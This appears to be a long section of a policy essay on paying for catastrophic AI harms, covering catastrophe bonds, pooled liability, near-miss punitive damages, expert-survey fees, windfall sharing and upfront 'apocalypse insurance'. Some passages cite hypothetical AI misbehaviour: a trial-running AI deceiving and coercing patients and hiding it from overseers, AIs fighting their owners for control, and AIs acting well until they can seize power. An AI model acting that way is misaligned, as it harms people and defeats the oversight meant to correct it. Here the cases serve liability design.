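A bond can be designed to pay out only after a court awards damages. This is accurate, but too slow for a family that has lost its home. The drug company Merck spent years in a dispute with its insurers over about $1.4 billion of losses from a 2017 cyberattack, which the insurers argued fell under their exclusion for acts of war. The two sides settled in January 2024, one day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case.

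A bond can instead pay when somebody measures a particular event, such as an AI system taking control of more than a certain amount of resources. Payment is fast, but the event may not match the harm. If the bond for the thousand people paid only when at least 150 of them were hurt, the 100 victims would receive nothing, and the $50,000 would stay in the account.

Another possible trigger is total AI losses across the industry. Victims then don't have to prove which firm's system hurt them, but a careful developer's bond may have to pay for a disaster that a reckless one caused. AI Frontiers suggests combining triggers, so that a measured event sets the money aside and a court later confirms who is liable. This protects investors against a false alarm, but victims have to wait for the court's ruling. A better design could release part of the money at once for medical care and housing.

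A related instrument, the AI Risk Bond, would let each developer define its own trigger. It is designed for present-day AI, including systems that exploit loopholes in their instructions or persistently make things up. Independent auditors would rate the developer's precautions and the trigger, and investors would use the ratings to decide what return to demand.

A simple model shows how the return would depend on the danger. Cautious investors will be equally happy with the bond and a safe asset when

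1 − e^(−ar) = (1 − q) × (1 − e^(−aR))

where q is the chance, as investors see it, that the trigger will be met and they will lose everything, r is what they get back per dollar from the safe asset, R is what they get back per dollar from the bond if nothing goes wrong, and a measures their caution. Suppose the safe asset returns $1.04 and a is 2. If q is 2%, the bond must return about $1.12. If q is 10%, it must return about $1.79. Once q reaches 12.5%, no return is high enough, just as no windfall share could make some risks acceptable to people whose enjoyment of money levels off.

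A developer can therefore raise money more cheaply by making its AI safer, which reduces q, but it can also reduce q by writing a narrower trigger. The model implies that investors would welcome a narrow trigger, because they keep their money whenever victims go unpaid. The theory behind the AI Risk Bond is that investors will demand a higher return if a trigger is too vague or too narrow, but this may well hold only for vague ones. The developer and the investors would then both prefer a narrow trigger, and nobody at the sale represents the people who might get hurt. A regulator, or a trustee acting for potential victims, should therefore set the trigger.

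### Making other AI firms pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that AI developers cover one another's unpaid damages. The proposal is modeled on American guaranty associations, through which insurers protect the customers of an insurer that fails.

Suppose an AI firm causes $100 billion of damage and can pay only $30 billion. The other developers would owe the remaining $70 billion, divided according to how risky each is. A formula could estimate a firm's riskiness from factors such as how much computing power it uses and how much it earns from AI. If four other firms had risk scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, they would pay $28 billion, $21 billion, $14 billion and $7 billion.

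This could raise far more than the other schemes. Trout notes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Friedman expects firms with so much to lose from a competitor's mistake would share safety techniques, inspect one another and set up a mutual insurer.

A firm may be less careful if its rivals have to pay for its mistakes. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible firm pay until it has nothing left before the others owe anything. But it may be unwise to bankrupt a firm that is best placed to stop further harm, or whose staff and technology might end up with somebody less scrupulous. In that case, the others could start paying once damages passed a fixed sum, and the responsible firm would repay them over time. Friedman also points out that a firm that can't pay already passes the cost to its victims, who can do much less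 than its rivals to restrain it.

Sharing liability may not lead firms to police one another, because they seem to find it easy to ignore a payment they might have to make one day. The American nuclear industry provides some evidence of this. Since 1975, operators have had to help pay for a large accident at any competitor's plant, but only after it happens. According to Trout, they didn't set up an effective body to regulate themselves until after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when they also began paying premiums in advance.

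The scheme also pays out only if a court finds somebody liable. If a disaster has many causes and victims can't prove that any one firm was responsible, the other firms owe nothing either.

These instruments can be combined. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) sketches a layered system in which private insurance pays the first $500 million or so and an industry-funded pool adds an amount in the low tens of billions. CSIS wants the federal government to back both. Public money should come last, so that developers and insurers still lose a great deal if a disaster happens.

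### Keeping the reserves out of AI shares

A fund that must pay after an AI disaster should not hold its money in AI shares. Suppose the developer in the opening example sets aside $50,000 of its own shares for the victims, and the project's failure cuts the shares' value by four-fifths. The fund then has $10,000, and each injured person gets $100 instead of $500. To have $50,000 after such a fall, the fund would have to start with $250,000 in shares.

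For a disaster fund, the average growth of AI shares matters much less than what they are worth on the day the fund has to pay. Shares are what AI companies can most easily give, and they may grow very fast if AI succeeds, so they may be a reasonable way to pay for a dividend in good times. If a developer contributes shares to a disaster fund, the fund should sell them early and put the proceeds into assets likely to hold their value, such as short-term government debt from several countries.

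A captive insurer's money is really its parent company's money, and CSIS calls a captive "a balance sheet partition". Shared residual liability has the same weakness on a larger scale, because it relies on the other AI firms still having money after the disaster. If the public loses trust in AI, or governments shut the industry down, the firms could all lose most of their value together. The firm that receives the $28 billion bill might then be unable to pay it. The scheme should require firms to put some of the money into safe assets every year, and count on their later contributions only for disasters that the rest of the industry would survive.

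### Where compensation runs out

The share of the damage these instruments could pay for depends on the size of the disaster. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports an estimate by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion of direct damage. The largest commercial cover Trout thinks possible would pay a fifth of that. An industry fund and the assets of several large technology companies might pay the rest, if those companies were still prosperous.

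A disaster on the scale of the Covid pandemic would cost far more than they could pay. Friedman cites an estimate that Covid cost the United States $16 trillion. The spare capital of all American property and casualty insurers is about $1.1 trillion, and they also need it to cover fires, storms and car crashes. If an AI disaster killed 100 million people, $20 billion would be $200 for each death, with nothing for the survivors' own injuries.

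Governments can borrow and tax on a scale that no insurer can match, so they could compensate people after some disasters that would ruin the insurance industry. But even a government needs an economy to tax and officials who can identify the victims, and a country may have neither if power grids fail across several continents for months. At that point the harm is uninsurable, and every instrument in this section stops working, because no firm, insurer or working court can make good the loss. Investors in a catastrophe bond may have put up the money years before, but the safe assets it is held in are worth only what people can still buy with them.

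If a catastrophe bond covered extinction, investors would accept a low coupon however likely extinction was, because they wouldn't be alive to bear the loss. The bond's price therefore wouldn't measure the danger. A developer can pay for the risk of extinction only in advance, either to a government that charges for the risk or directly to the people exposed to it.

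## Charging developers for disasters that no one could pay for afterwards

When a disaster is too large for insurance, catastrophe bonds or pooled liability to cover, the threat of a lawsuit doesn't make developers careful enough either. A judgment-proof firm loses everything it owns whether the damage is two or a thousand times its assets, so it has no financial reason to prefer the smaller disaster.

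In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) imagines a developer that owns $5 billion and could cause $200 billion of damage. The developer chooses between three levels of precaution. Each total in the table is the cost of the precautions plus the average loss from a disaster. Society would lose the full $200 billion in a disaster, but the developer can't lose more than $5 billion.

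| Precautions | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total for the developer | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The developer does best with the basic precautions, even though the comprehensive ones are best for society. Moving from advanced to comprehensive precautions costs $150 million and saves society $800 million on average, but saves the developer only $20 million.

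If the disaster also stopped the courts from working, the developer would pay no damages. It might still take precautions to protect its own business and staff, but the law would give it no further reason to. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls this an "extreme judgment-proof problem". A government can instead charge the developer while the developer has money and the courts are open, either after a smaller accident or before anything has gone wrong.

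### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes that courts charge AI developers for the risk of a disaster too large for anyone to pay for, whenever a smaller accident reveals that risk. Courts normally award compensatory damages, which cover what the victims lost. They can add punitive damages, usually when the defendant was malicious or reckless. Weil would have courts add them even without malice or recklessness if the accident could easily have been a catastrophe.

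Suppose a developer's carelessness creates two risks:

- a 1% chance of an accident that costs $100 million, which the developer can pay, and
- a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss that nobody can collect.

On average, the accident costs $1 million and the larger loss costs $100 million. Under ordinary law, the developer expects to pay $1 million for carelessness that costs other people $101 million on average. A court can collect the other $100 million only if the accident happens, which has a 1% chance, so the punitive damages must be $100 million ÷ 1%, or $10 billion. With the $100 million in ordinary damages for the accident itself, the developer then has a 1% chance of paying $10.1 billion, or $101 million on average.

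*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) gives a hypothetical example of such an accident. An AI system running a trial of a risky drug can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court decides that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, which is split among the patients, so each receives $20 million on top of the $100,000.

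These figures still have to be divided by the probability of the accident. An award of $2 billion is right only if an accident like this was certain to happen. If it had a 1% chance, the developer would expect to pay $20 million for a $2 billion risk, so the award would have to be $200 billion.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a fuller formula for the punitive damages S that one plaintiff should receive:

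S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is the expected total of all losses the developer could pay for. In the worked example, N and CP are each $100 million and CT is $1 million, so the result is $10 billion if EP and EA are equal.

EP measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and EA is the average EP across all payable injuries. If precautions that halve the chance of the injury also halve the chance of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they reduce the chance of catastrophe by only a tenth, EP is about 0.2. So if preventing deception did about five times as much to prevent a catastrophe as preventing simple dosing errors, a patient whom the system deceived would receive about five times as much in punitive damages as one who suffered an equal loss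 from a dosing error.

### Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed a simpler rule in *Foom Liability*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. "Foom" is a nickname for an AI that improves itself so fast that its owners lose control before they notice anything wrong. Hanson expects many near misses for every such disaster, and would make AI owners pay for harm in those cases even if they had been careful. The damages would be

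D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm to the victims, M and F are numbers that lawmakers choose, and N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs are that the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, deceived people on purpose, had negligent monitors, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole from others.

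If M and H are both $10 million and F is 3, an accident with three of the signs would cost the owner $540 million, and one with all eight would cost about $131 billion. Few owners could pay that, so Hanson would require them to carry insurance. The rule would cost little if such disasters are unlikely, because owners would rarely see the signs.

Hanson wanted a fixed formula to give judges and juries less discretion. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil called the formula fairly arbitrary. It gives every sign the same weight and doesn't account for how likely the catastrophe was. Many of the signs are also matters of degree, so a jury would still have to decide whether a system counted as "self-improving". But a developer could work out roughly what it would owe, which is hard under Weil's formula until somebody can estimate N.

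### Removing the warnings but not the danger

Both schemes depend on small accidents, which gives developers a reason to prevent those accidents even if they do nothing about the larger danger. Weil's formula is meant to remove this incentive. If the developer in the worked example cuts the chance of a small accident from 1% to 0.1%, the award rises from $10 billion to $100 billion, so expected punitive damages stay at $100 million.

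That works only if the developer can pay $100 billion. Suppose it owns $20 billion. It now has a 0.1% chance of losing $20 billion, or $20 million on average, compared with $101 million before. It has cut its expected bill by four-fifths without changing the chance of a catastrophe. The judgment-proof problem has returned because the developer can't pay the punitive damages in full. For this developer, the problem returns whenever the chance of a warning accident falls below about half a percent.

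Weil told AXRP that he worries about this failure. In *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024), he concedes that his remedy doesn't work for dangers that are unlikely to produce warning accidents. An AI capable enough to cause a catastrophe might also be capable enough to behave well until it can succeed. Weil answers that some dangerous systems will be short-sighted or will try to seize control and fail, and that developers need only expect a few such cases for the threat of liability to work.

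Developers could also avoid finding out how dangerous their systems are. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits discourages firms from testing for risks and disclosing them, because the results become evidence against the firms. Weil's rule could make this worse, since a test that revealed a chance of catastrophe would increase the punitive damages. His formula also counts what a developer should have known, but a court would find it hard to establish what a test that nobody ran would have shown.

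### Fees set by a survey of experts

Trout would charge developers before any accident happens. Anyone who trains a model with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to join a state indemnity programme and pay a fee for each training run. The fee would equal the expected cost of disasters too large to insure. In the worked example, the fee for a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss would be $100 million.

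A government agency would estimate how bad each disaster would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate in a regular survey how likely it is. The difficulty is getting the experts to answer honestly.

Trout therefore suggests the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer it. Experts earn more for an answer that is more common than the group predicted.

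Suppose a hundred experts say whether a kind of model has at least a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a particular disaster within five years. On average they predict that 25% will say yes, but 40% say yes. The score for an answer is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. "Yes" scores ln(40 ÷ 25), or 0.47, and "no" scores ln(60 ÷ 75), or −0.22.

Experts have a reason to answer honestly because people reasonably treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. An expert who has seen signs of danger will suspect that others have seen them too, and so will expect "yes" to be more common than the whole group predicts. Answering "yes" gives that expert the best chance of a high score, as long as most of the others are honest.

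The method rewards honesty rather than accuracy. If every expert overlooks the same danger, their honest estimates will be much too low, and so will the fee.

Developers have a reason to understate the risk, since a higher estimate means a higher fee. Trout would either make the rewards for honest answers much larger or ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee. Most of the experts would be independent, and the state would fine collusion heavily.

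A fee tied only to computing power also wouldn't reward developers for taking precautions. Trout criticises the fees that American nuclear operators paid for state indemnity because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, so running the plant more safely didn't reduce them. If the survey asks only about models of a certain size, careful and reckless developers will pay the same for those models, so the experts would need to judge each developer's precautions separately.

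### The dispute between Trout and Weil

Trout has four objections to Weil's punitive damages. They would be an unprecedented use of tort law and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Small accidents that are closely related to catastrophes may be hard to find. Courts would estimate the larger risk inconsistently and without much of the available information. Finally, the signal to developers would be so unclear that they might prefer to spend money on lawyers rather than on safety.

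Weil largely concedes the legal objection. He told AXRP that courts are unlikely to make such a large change on their own. He would prefer legislation, which could also give developers the fair warning that due process requires. Weil responds to doubts about the quality of the estimates by arguing that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of the danger, and that a jury knows more than a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. Juries' errors would also matter little if their estimates were too high as often as too low, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average.

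That last reply doesn't account for a developer with a very good legal team, which would push awards down, so the errors would not cancel out. Weil's proposal for compulsory insurance may help, since an insurer would charge the developer before anything went wrong, but insurers would price in the effect of good lawyers too.

Weil had argued against up-front taxes on AI risk before Trout published this scheme. He told AXRP that a tax works for carbon dioxide because every tonne does the same damage, whereas two AI systems of the same size can differ greatly in danger. If a regulator could measure each system's danger before release, it could simply decide whether to allow the release.

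Trout's approach seems better for dangers that give no warning, because the developer pays whether or not there is a small accident. Weil's seems better for dangers that experts have overlooked, provided an accident reveals them. A government could use both, as long as it deducted the fees from any later punitive damages so that developers didn't pay twice for the same risk. Trout has since proposed the compulsory catastrophe insurance described earlier.

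### Who receives the money

A charge deters a developer who expects to pay it, whoever gets the money, but it compensates people only if the money reaches those who were in danger or got hurt. Weil and Trout are mainly interested in deterrence, and their schemes do little for most people exposed to the larger risk.

In Weil's example, each patient receives $20.1 million for a $100,000 injury, while everyone else who faced the risk of a $1 trillion disaster receives nothing. By the earlier tests, the developer pays for the right reason and perhaps in the right amount, but to the wrong people. Weil considers a law that would move part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. In a June 2024 note, Hanson proposes limiting what the victims receive and giving the rest to "a much more diffuse recipient", which could in principle be the whole public.

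Under Trout's scheme, the fees would go to the state, which would spend them on AI programmes in the public interest. Developers would choose safety research projects to support, and the state would add more money to the projects with more contributors. This may be an excellent use of the money, but it creates no reserve for victims. They would depend on the state's promise to cover the developer's liability, and Trout notes that governments couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe either.

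The same split between deterrence and compensation appears in current legislative proposals. The Future of Life Institute (2026) published a model bill that would make developers of the most advanced models liable even when they were not careless. Victims could sue for compensation, alone or as a group. State attorneys general could also seek civil penalties, which normally go to the government.

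A government could instead divide the charges among everyone at risk. In the worked example, a $100 million fee comes to 1.25 cents for each of eight billion people. If each life is valued at $10 million, as in the American figures used earlier, the charge for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be $80 billion, or $10 each. For a 1% chance, it would be $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year, or $100,000 each. Even if the average life were valued at a tenth of the American figure, no developer could pay, so charging in full for a danger of that size would amount to a ban.

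### Whether sharing profits makes developers safer

Charging developers for risk may not stop them from racing each other. Weil warns that winner-take-all competition could create dangers that liability doesn't fully address. A windfall share might help, because it makes winning less valuable.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, test the idea by adding the Clause to an earlier model of an AI race, which works as follows:

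1. Each firm has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. This is the chance that its AI causes no disaster.
2. Safety slows a firm down. The firm with the highest capability minus safety wins.
3. A disaster leaves every firm with 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e measures how bad it is to lose compared with a disaster.

Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead in capability and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses safety s, its rival can overtake by choosing slightly less than s − 0.2. Overtaking is worth about s − 0.2 to the rival and losing is worth 0.5 × s, so the rival will overtake if s is above 0.4. The leader therefore can't choose a safety level above 0.4 without losing, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

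Suppose both firms have promised to give part of the prize to good causes if they win, and each values a donated dollar at 60% of a dollar it keeps. The loser benefits from the donation as much as the winner does, so the firm that is behind has less to gain from overtaking, and the leader can be safer.

| Share of the prize given away | Chance of disaster | Average value to the winner |
|---|---|---|
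| None | 60% | 0.40 |
| 10% | 57% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 36% | 0.51 |
| 71% | None | 0.71 |
| 100% | None | 0.60 |

The winner does best by giving away 71%, because without the agreement it would probably never collect the prize. Bova and colleagues find that this holds quite widely. In their main case, two firms that don't yet know who is ahead would both gain by promising to give away the entire prize, if they consider doing so at most 40% as bad as a disaster. Firms have more reason to sign when there are more competitors or the race is otherwise more dangerous, and they rarely want to abandon the agreement once they learn who is ahead.

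Sharing profits reduces the chance of disaster substantially only if the share is very large. In the worked example of the Windfall Clause, the firm gives away a little under 10% of its profits, which in this model would reduce the chance of disaster by only three percentage points. The model also assumes that there is a single winner and that every competitor signs and trusts the winner to pay, so one firm that refuses to sign could undo the agreement.

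In the model, firms fear a disaster because they would lose the prize. They ignore harm to everyone else, so a windfall share does nothing about the judgment-proof problem. The model also assumes that safety slows firms down but takes no money, so it leaves out how sharing could make firms less careful. Suppose a $50 million precaution raises the chance of a $10 billion profit by one percentage point. The extra chance is worth $100 million, so the firm buys the precaution. If the firm must give away 60% of the profit, the extra chance is worth only $40 million, so it doesn't buy the precaution.

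The model also leaves out the public, and a promised share would change what people want from AI policy. Like the firms, they would care less about who wins, so they might be less anxious for their own country to get there first. But they would have more reason to want superintelligence soon. If everyone will receive $40,000 a year once it arrives, each year of delay costs each person $40,000.

An American who values their life at $10 million should still accept a year's delay if it lowers their chance of dying by more than 0.4 percentage points. But people can see a missing payment more easily than a reduction in risk, which they have to take on an expert's word. A politician who promised earlier payments might well win votes. A scheme could reduce this pressure by paying the full share only if independent assessors had found the system safe enough before its release, so that people would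 lose money if the developer rushed.

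## Paying people before the outcome is known

A charge on developers can compensate people for the risk of extinction only if the money reaches them while they are alive to spend it. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that works on AI risk, describes such a charge, which he calls "apocalypse insurance". Developers would make advance payments to everyone they endanger, and the payments would rise with the danger.

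### Apocalypse insurance

Soares starts from ordinary liability insurance. Suppose each of a hundred firms has a 1% chance of causing ten times as much damage as it could pay for. If none is insured, the victims of a firm that causes such damage go mostly unpaid. If each firm puts about a tenth of its assets into a common fund, the fund can cover one such loss.

An insurer can't do the same for extinction. It would be willing to sell a policy for almost nothing, because nobody would ever make a claim. Levine (2025) points out in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* that if AI wipes out humanity, there will be nobody left to sue. A law that only required developers to insure against extinction would cost them very little and wouldn't protect anyone.

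Soares would therefore pay the premium to the people at risk instead of to an insurer. They would receive it immediately and keep it whatever happened. Critics have objected that this isn't insurance, and they are right that the term is wrong, because the money is an upfront payment for the risk.

Paying people before the outcome is known treats risk as something that can be traded. For example, planes occasionally crash, so a householder under a flight path could in principle charge the airline a tiny sum for the danger. This would give the airline a reason to fly safer planes, and both sides would gain if the flights were worth more to the airline than the sum. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that can't afford what people would charge for a danger shouldn't create it.

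Soares regards it as a form of theft to take large risks with other people's lives without being able to cover the damage, because the developer keeps the gains if it succeeds and everyone else bears the losses if it fails. The argument is meant to persuade libertarians, who tend to oppose regulation but agree that the law should prevent theft. Some of them would reject the comparison. The economist Murray Rothbard held that people may use force only against an immediate and direct threat, since otherwise vague future dangers could excuse any tyranny. "Theft" is also an odd word for a risk that, if Bowen is right, may leave people no worse off. But Soares could make the same argument without the word, since a developer that can't pay for the harm it might do is still getting something valuable from everyone it endangers without paying them for it.

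Apocalypse insurance is mainly an argument that developers are now taking something they haven't paid for. Soares doesn't offer a worked-out policy or expect any government to adopt one. Nobody has settled, for example, how to measure the risk or whether the developer owes anything on behalf of future generations. In practice, Soares wants states to enforce a worldwide halt to AI development until researchers know how to do it safely.

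### Bets on the end of the world

Even someone who expects to die can benefit from money paid in advance, and a few people have made bets on that basis. In a 2012 post for Econlib, the economist Garett Jones explained that people who predict the end of the world should ask for their money now, because they can't collect winnings afterward. In his example, someone who expects a disaster within 12 years takes $1 today. They keep it if the disaster comes, and otherwise pay back about $2, or perhaps $4 if they have no collateral. Jones calls this an "uninsurance policy" because the seller collects the premium first and pays out only if things turn out fine.

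The best-known bet of this kind is between the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that Soares heads. Caplan (2017) published the terms:

- Caplan pays Yudkowsky $100 at once.
- Yudkowsky pays Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030.
- The world has not ended if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface.
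- Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world, though it is hard to see how he would collect.
- If either of them dies first, the claim or the debt can pass to their heirs.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet using a method he summarizes as "the optimist prepays the pessimist." Greg Colbourn received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030.

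Yudkowsky had suggested something similar in 2007 as a way to find out when people expected the world to change beyond recognition. Suppose one person thinks gold will become worthless in 2020, and another expects this in 2030. The second person pays the first an ounce of gold a year from 2010 to 2020. If gold still has value in 2020, the first pays back two ounces a year until 2030. If enough people traded such contracts, the prices might show when they expected the change.

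Robin Hanson replied that the prices would only reproduce interest rates, which already reflect both people's impatience and their doubts about repayment. Yudkowsky accepted this. The economist Scott Sumner made a similar objection to the bet with Caplan. He asked how it differed from any other loan, since a mortgage wouldn't have to be repaid after the world ended either.

The objection is largely correct. Caplan describes the first bet as mainly a prediction that interest rates, after inflation, will stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which $100 grows to $200 in 13 years. Colbourn's terms are harsher, because doubling the money in under four years takes about 19% a year. If Colbourn could borrow $250 from a bank at 5% after inflation, he would owe about $304 after four years instead of $500. The bank loan would be the better deal however certain he was that the world would end, because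 he would repay either debt only if it didn't.

The bets are therefore weak evidence of what anyone believes. Yudkowsky said he got the idea for his bet partly from a joke about using Caplan's remarkable record of winning bets to save the world. Caplan thinks people who took AI doom seriously would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. But someone who puts the chance of doom at 20% would expect an 80% chance of having to repay the debt, and a bank would want collateral.

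People who receive an upfront payment never have to repay it. An ordinary loan would not compensate them for the danger from AI. If a developer lent a girl in Azerbaijan $100 and wanted $200 back in 2030, it would be paying her little or nothing for that danger.

Still, a bet of this kind could turn a windfall share into money she could use before the danger. Suppose a developer has promised her $200 from its profits in 2030 if AI goes well. She could take $100 from an optimist today and hand over the $200 when it arrived. But the optimist would have to trust the developer, and would offer much less for a share that depends on enormous profits than for a debt that is due whenever humanity survives.

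### How much the timing changes the price

A payment must be larger if it comes after the danger, and a simple example shows by how much. Suppose that a person's life has two equal periods, each worth 6 units at today's consumption, that multiplying consumption by x adds ln(x) units, and that AI brings a 10% chance of death before the second period. On average, the person loses 10% of 6 units, or 0.6.

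An upfront payment has to make up those 0.6 units in the first period, so ln(x) must be 0.6 and x must be 1.82. A payment made only to survivors has to make up the same loss in the second period, which the person has a 90% chance of reaching, so 0.9 × ln(x) must be 0.6 and x must be 1.95. This matches the earlier result from the acceptance condition for a 10% risk.

| Risk of death | Consumption needed in the first period, if paid upfront | Consumption needed in the second period, if paid only on survival |
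|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35% more than today | 37% more |
| 10% | 82% more | 95% more |
| 25% | 4.5 times today's | 7.4 times |

At a 10% risk, the two schemes cost nearly the same. If the developer pays only when AI succeeds, it pays survivors more but pays the dead nothing, so the average cost is 85% of one period's consumption, compared with 82% if it pays upfront.

For extinction, paying upfront only slightly reduces the amount owed. Its main advantage is that the payment is certain to arrive. In the earlier calculation, an even chance of a broken promise nearly doubled the consumption a survivor would need at a 10% risk, but someone who has already been paid doesn't face that uncertainty.

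The timing matters more for large risks if the value of extra money falls quickly as people get richer. On the levelling curve used earlier, u = 7 − 1/x, compensating someone for a 14% risk takes 6.25 times today's consumption if the money comes first and 43 times if it comes afterwards. No payment is enough once the risk reaches 1 in 6 if the money comes first, or 1 in 7 if it comes afterwards.

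An upfront payment can be smaller if people can save some of it. At a 10% risk on the first curve, someone who divides the money sensibly between the two periods needs a payment of only 74% of one period's consumption, rather than 82%. Saving matters most when the danger is close. Suppose a person has 40 years left and the danger comes after five. If they had to spend the whole payment in those five years, they would need about 67 times their usual consumption. If they can save, they need only enough to consume 95% more before the danger and 75% more afterwards, but most of the payment is then for years they may not live to see.

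The calculation leaves out where the money would come from. One person can consume more today by borrowing, but the whole world can't, because the extra food, houses and doctors would have to exist already. To compensate everyone in advance for a 10% risk, developers would have to nearly double what humanity consumes before AI had made anyone richer. A windfall share avoids this problem because it comes out of the larger economy that AI is supposed to create.

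Full upfront payment is therefore feasible only for small risks. Compensating people for a 0.1% risk would require raising their consumption by 0.6%, which is still hundreds of billions of dollars a year worldwide.

### Objections to paying in advance

There is no agreed price for the risk. One critic of Soares's idea calculated what the industry would owe using a fairly low estimate of the danger. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, had put the chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100 at 0.38%. If the world is worth 20 years of its output and developers pay in 77 yearly instalments, they would owe about $100 billion a year. That is roughly $12 per person each year, or about $950 over the whole period. But this leaves out the value of people's lives. At the American figure of $10 million per life, the same 0.38% risk is worth $38,000 per person.

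*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much consumption a society should give up to avoid extinction risk. The amount rises with the growth that AI would bring and falls as people become more impatient. In one version, the long-run risk seems almost negligible, yet a patient planner would still give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid it.

Developers pay nothing now, and these disagreements don't justify keeping the charge at zero. A government could base the charge on the lowest estimate that serious forecasters defend and raise it as evidence came in. People would probably receive too little at first, but developers would have little reason to call the figure alarmist.

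**Some people would refuse any sum.** Another critic would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but would refuse any amount if they already had $50 million. Since extinction threatens everyone, a single rich person's refusal could make the whole project unaffordable.

How much this matters depends on the size of the risk. People who cross streets and live under flight paths can't consistently say that no sum would make up for a one-in-a-million chance of death, and a court or legislature could reasonably set a price for them. At 16%, many people would refuse for good reasons, and the levelling curve gives similar results. If no affordable sum would satisfy them, that is a reason for the developer not to go ahead.

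**Developers that have paid people may feel free to endanger them.** A reader with experience of the insurance business told Soares about a careless furniture mover who destroyed a family's heirlooms and didn't apologise, because the damage was insured. The family spent months pursuing the claim, but the insurer paid almost nothing because the heirlooms had no market value. A developer that had paid everyone $12 might take the same attitude to safety as the mover, or as the dining club that pays for the restaurants it wrecks.

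The charge should fall when a developer takes better precautions, and paying it should not exempt the developer from safety laws or later lawsuits. If people had to give up their right to sue in exchange for $12, a disaster survivor could be worse off than under ordinary law.

Parents can't leave money to children who would also die in an extinction. But they can spend an upfront payment on their children now, and each child could be paid too. Even so, the mother in the earlier example, who has twice as much to lose from extinction, would need 3.3 times her usual consumption in the first period, instead of 1.82 times, to accept a 10% risk. A scheme that uses the ordinary value of a life will underpay her.

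**A trust for future generations couldn't compensate people who are never born.** It would pay out only if humanity survived. Philosophers disagree about whether people who never exist can have a complaint. If a government thinks their loss counts, it can charge developers more and spend the extra on making AI safer. That wouldn't compensate anyone for never being born, but it would give developers a reason to be careful and might help future people come into existence.

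### Letting developers pay with promises

Soares would let developers make some of their payments from the value their technology later creates. This sounds reasonable, since a young company may have strong prospects but little cash. Soares sees two complications.

Much of the future may not belong to the developer. If superintelligence lets humanity settle other galaxies, the firm that built it can't compensate people for the danger by offering them galaxies that they already have as much right to as anyone else. To pay them before the outcome is known, the firm could at most borrow against its own share.

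Perhaps a developer should count only the gains that would not have happened without it. If a safer group would have produced nearly the same benefits a few years later, the first developer can offer only a few extra years of those benefits.

The critic who calculated the $100 billion bill thought the allowance made the whole plan almost worthless. Suppose OpenAI announces that it will keep 10% of the universe and give humanity the other 90%. When the bill for apocalypse insurance arrives, it offers to keep 9% instead. One percent of the universe is worth far more than $100 billion, so the company has paid in full, but only the numbers in an imaginary account have changed. People are in as much danger as before and have received nothing they can use.

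The same critic also saw a problem with forbidding such promises. A project with a 0.38% chance of destroying the world and a 99% chance of creating a utopia might be impossible to pay for in cash, even though many people would want it to go ahead. Soares agreed that the scheme was underspecified but repeated that the point was the principle.

A market could settle part of this dispute. If a developer's future profits are worth as much as it says, investors should be willing to lend against them, and the developer can pay people with the borrowed cash. If investors won't accept the promise at close to its stated value, it is unfair to make the girl in Azerbaijan accept it. So a promise should count towards the bill only at the price somebody will pay for it today.

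### Shares that people can sell

An equity stake in the developer already has a price. Like a windfall share, it is a claim on later profits, but its owner may be able to sell it before those profits arrive.

If a developer worth $1 trillion gave a tenth of its shares to the world's eight billion people, each person's stake would be worth $12.50. What they could do with it would depend on whether they owned it themselves or a fund held it for them and passed on only the dividends.

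| What happens | Shares that people can sell | Shares locked in a fund |
|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome is known | $12.50 for anyone who sells | Nothing until the developer pays dividends |
| AI succeeds | Dividends and a higher price for anyone who kept the shares | Dividends |
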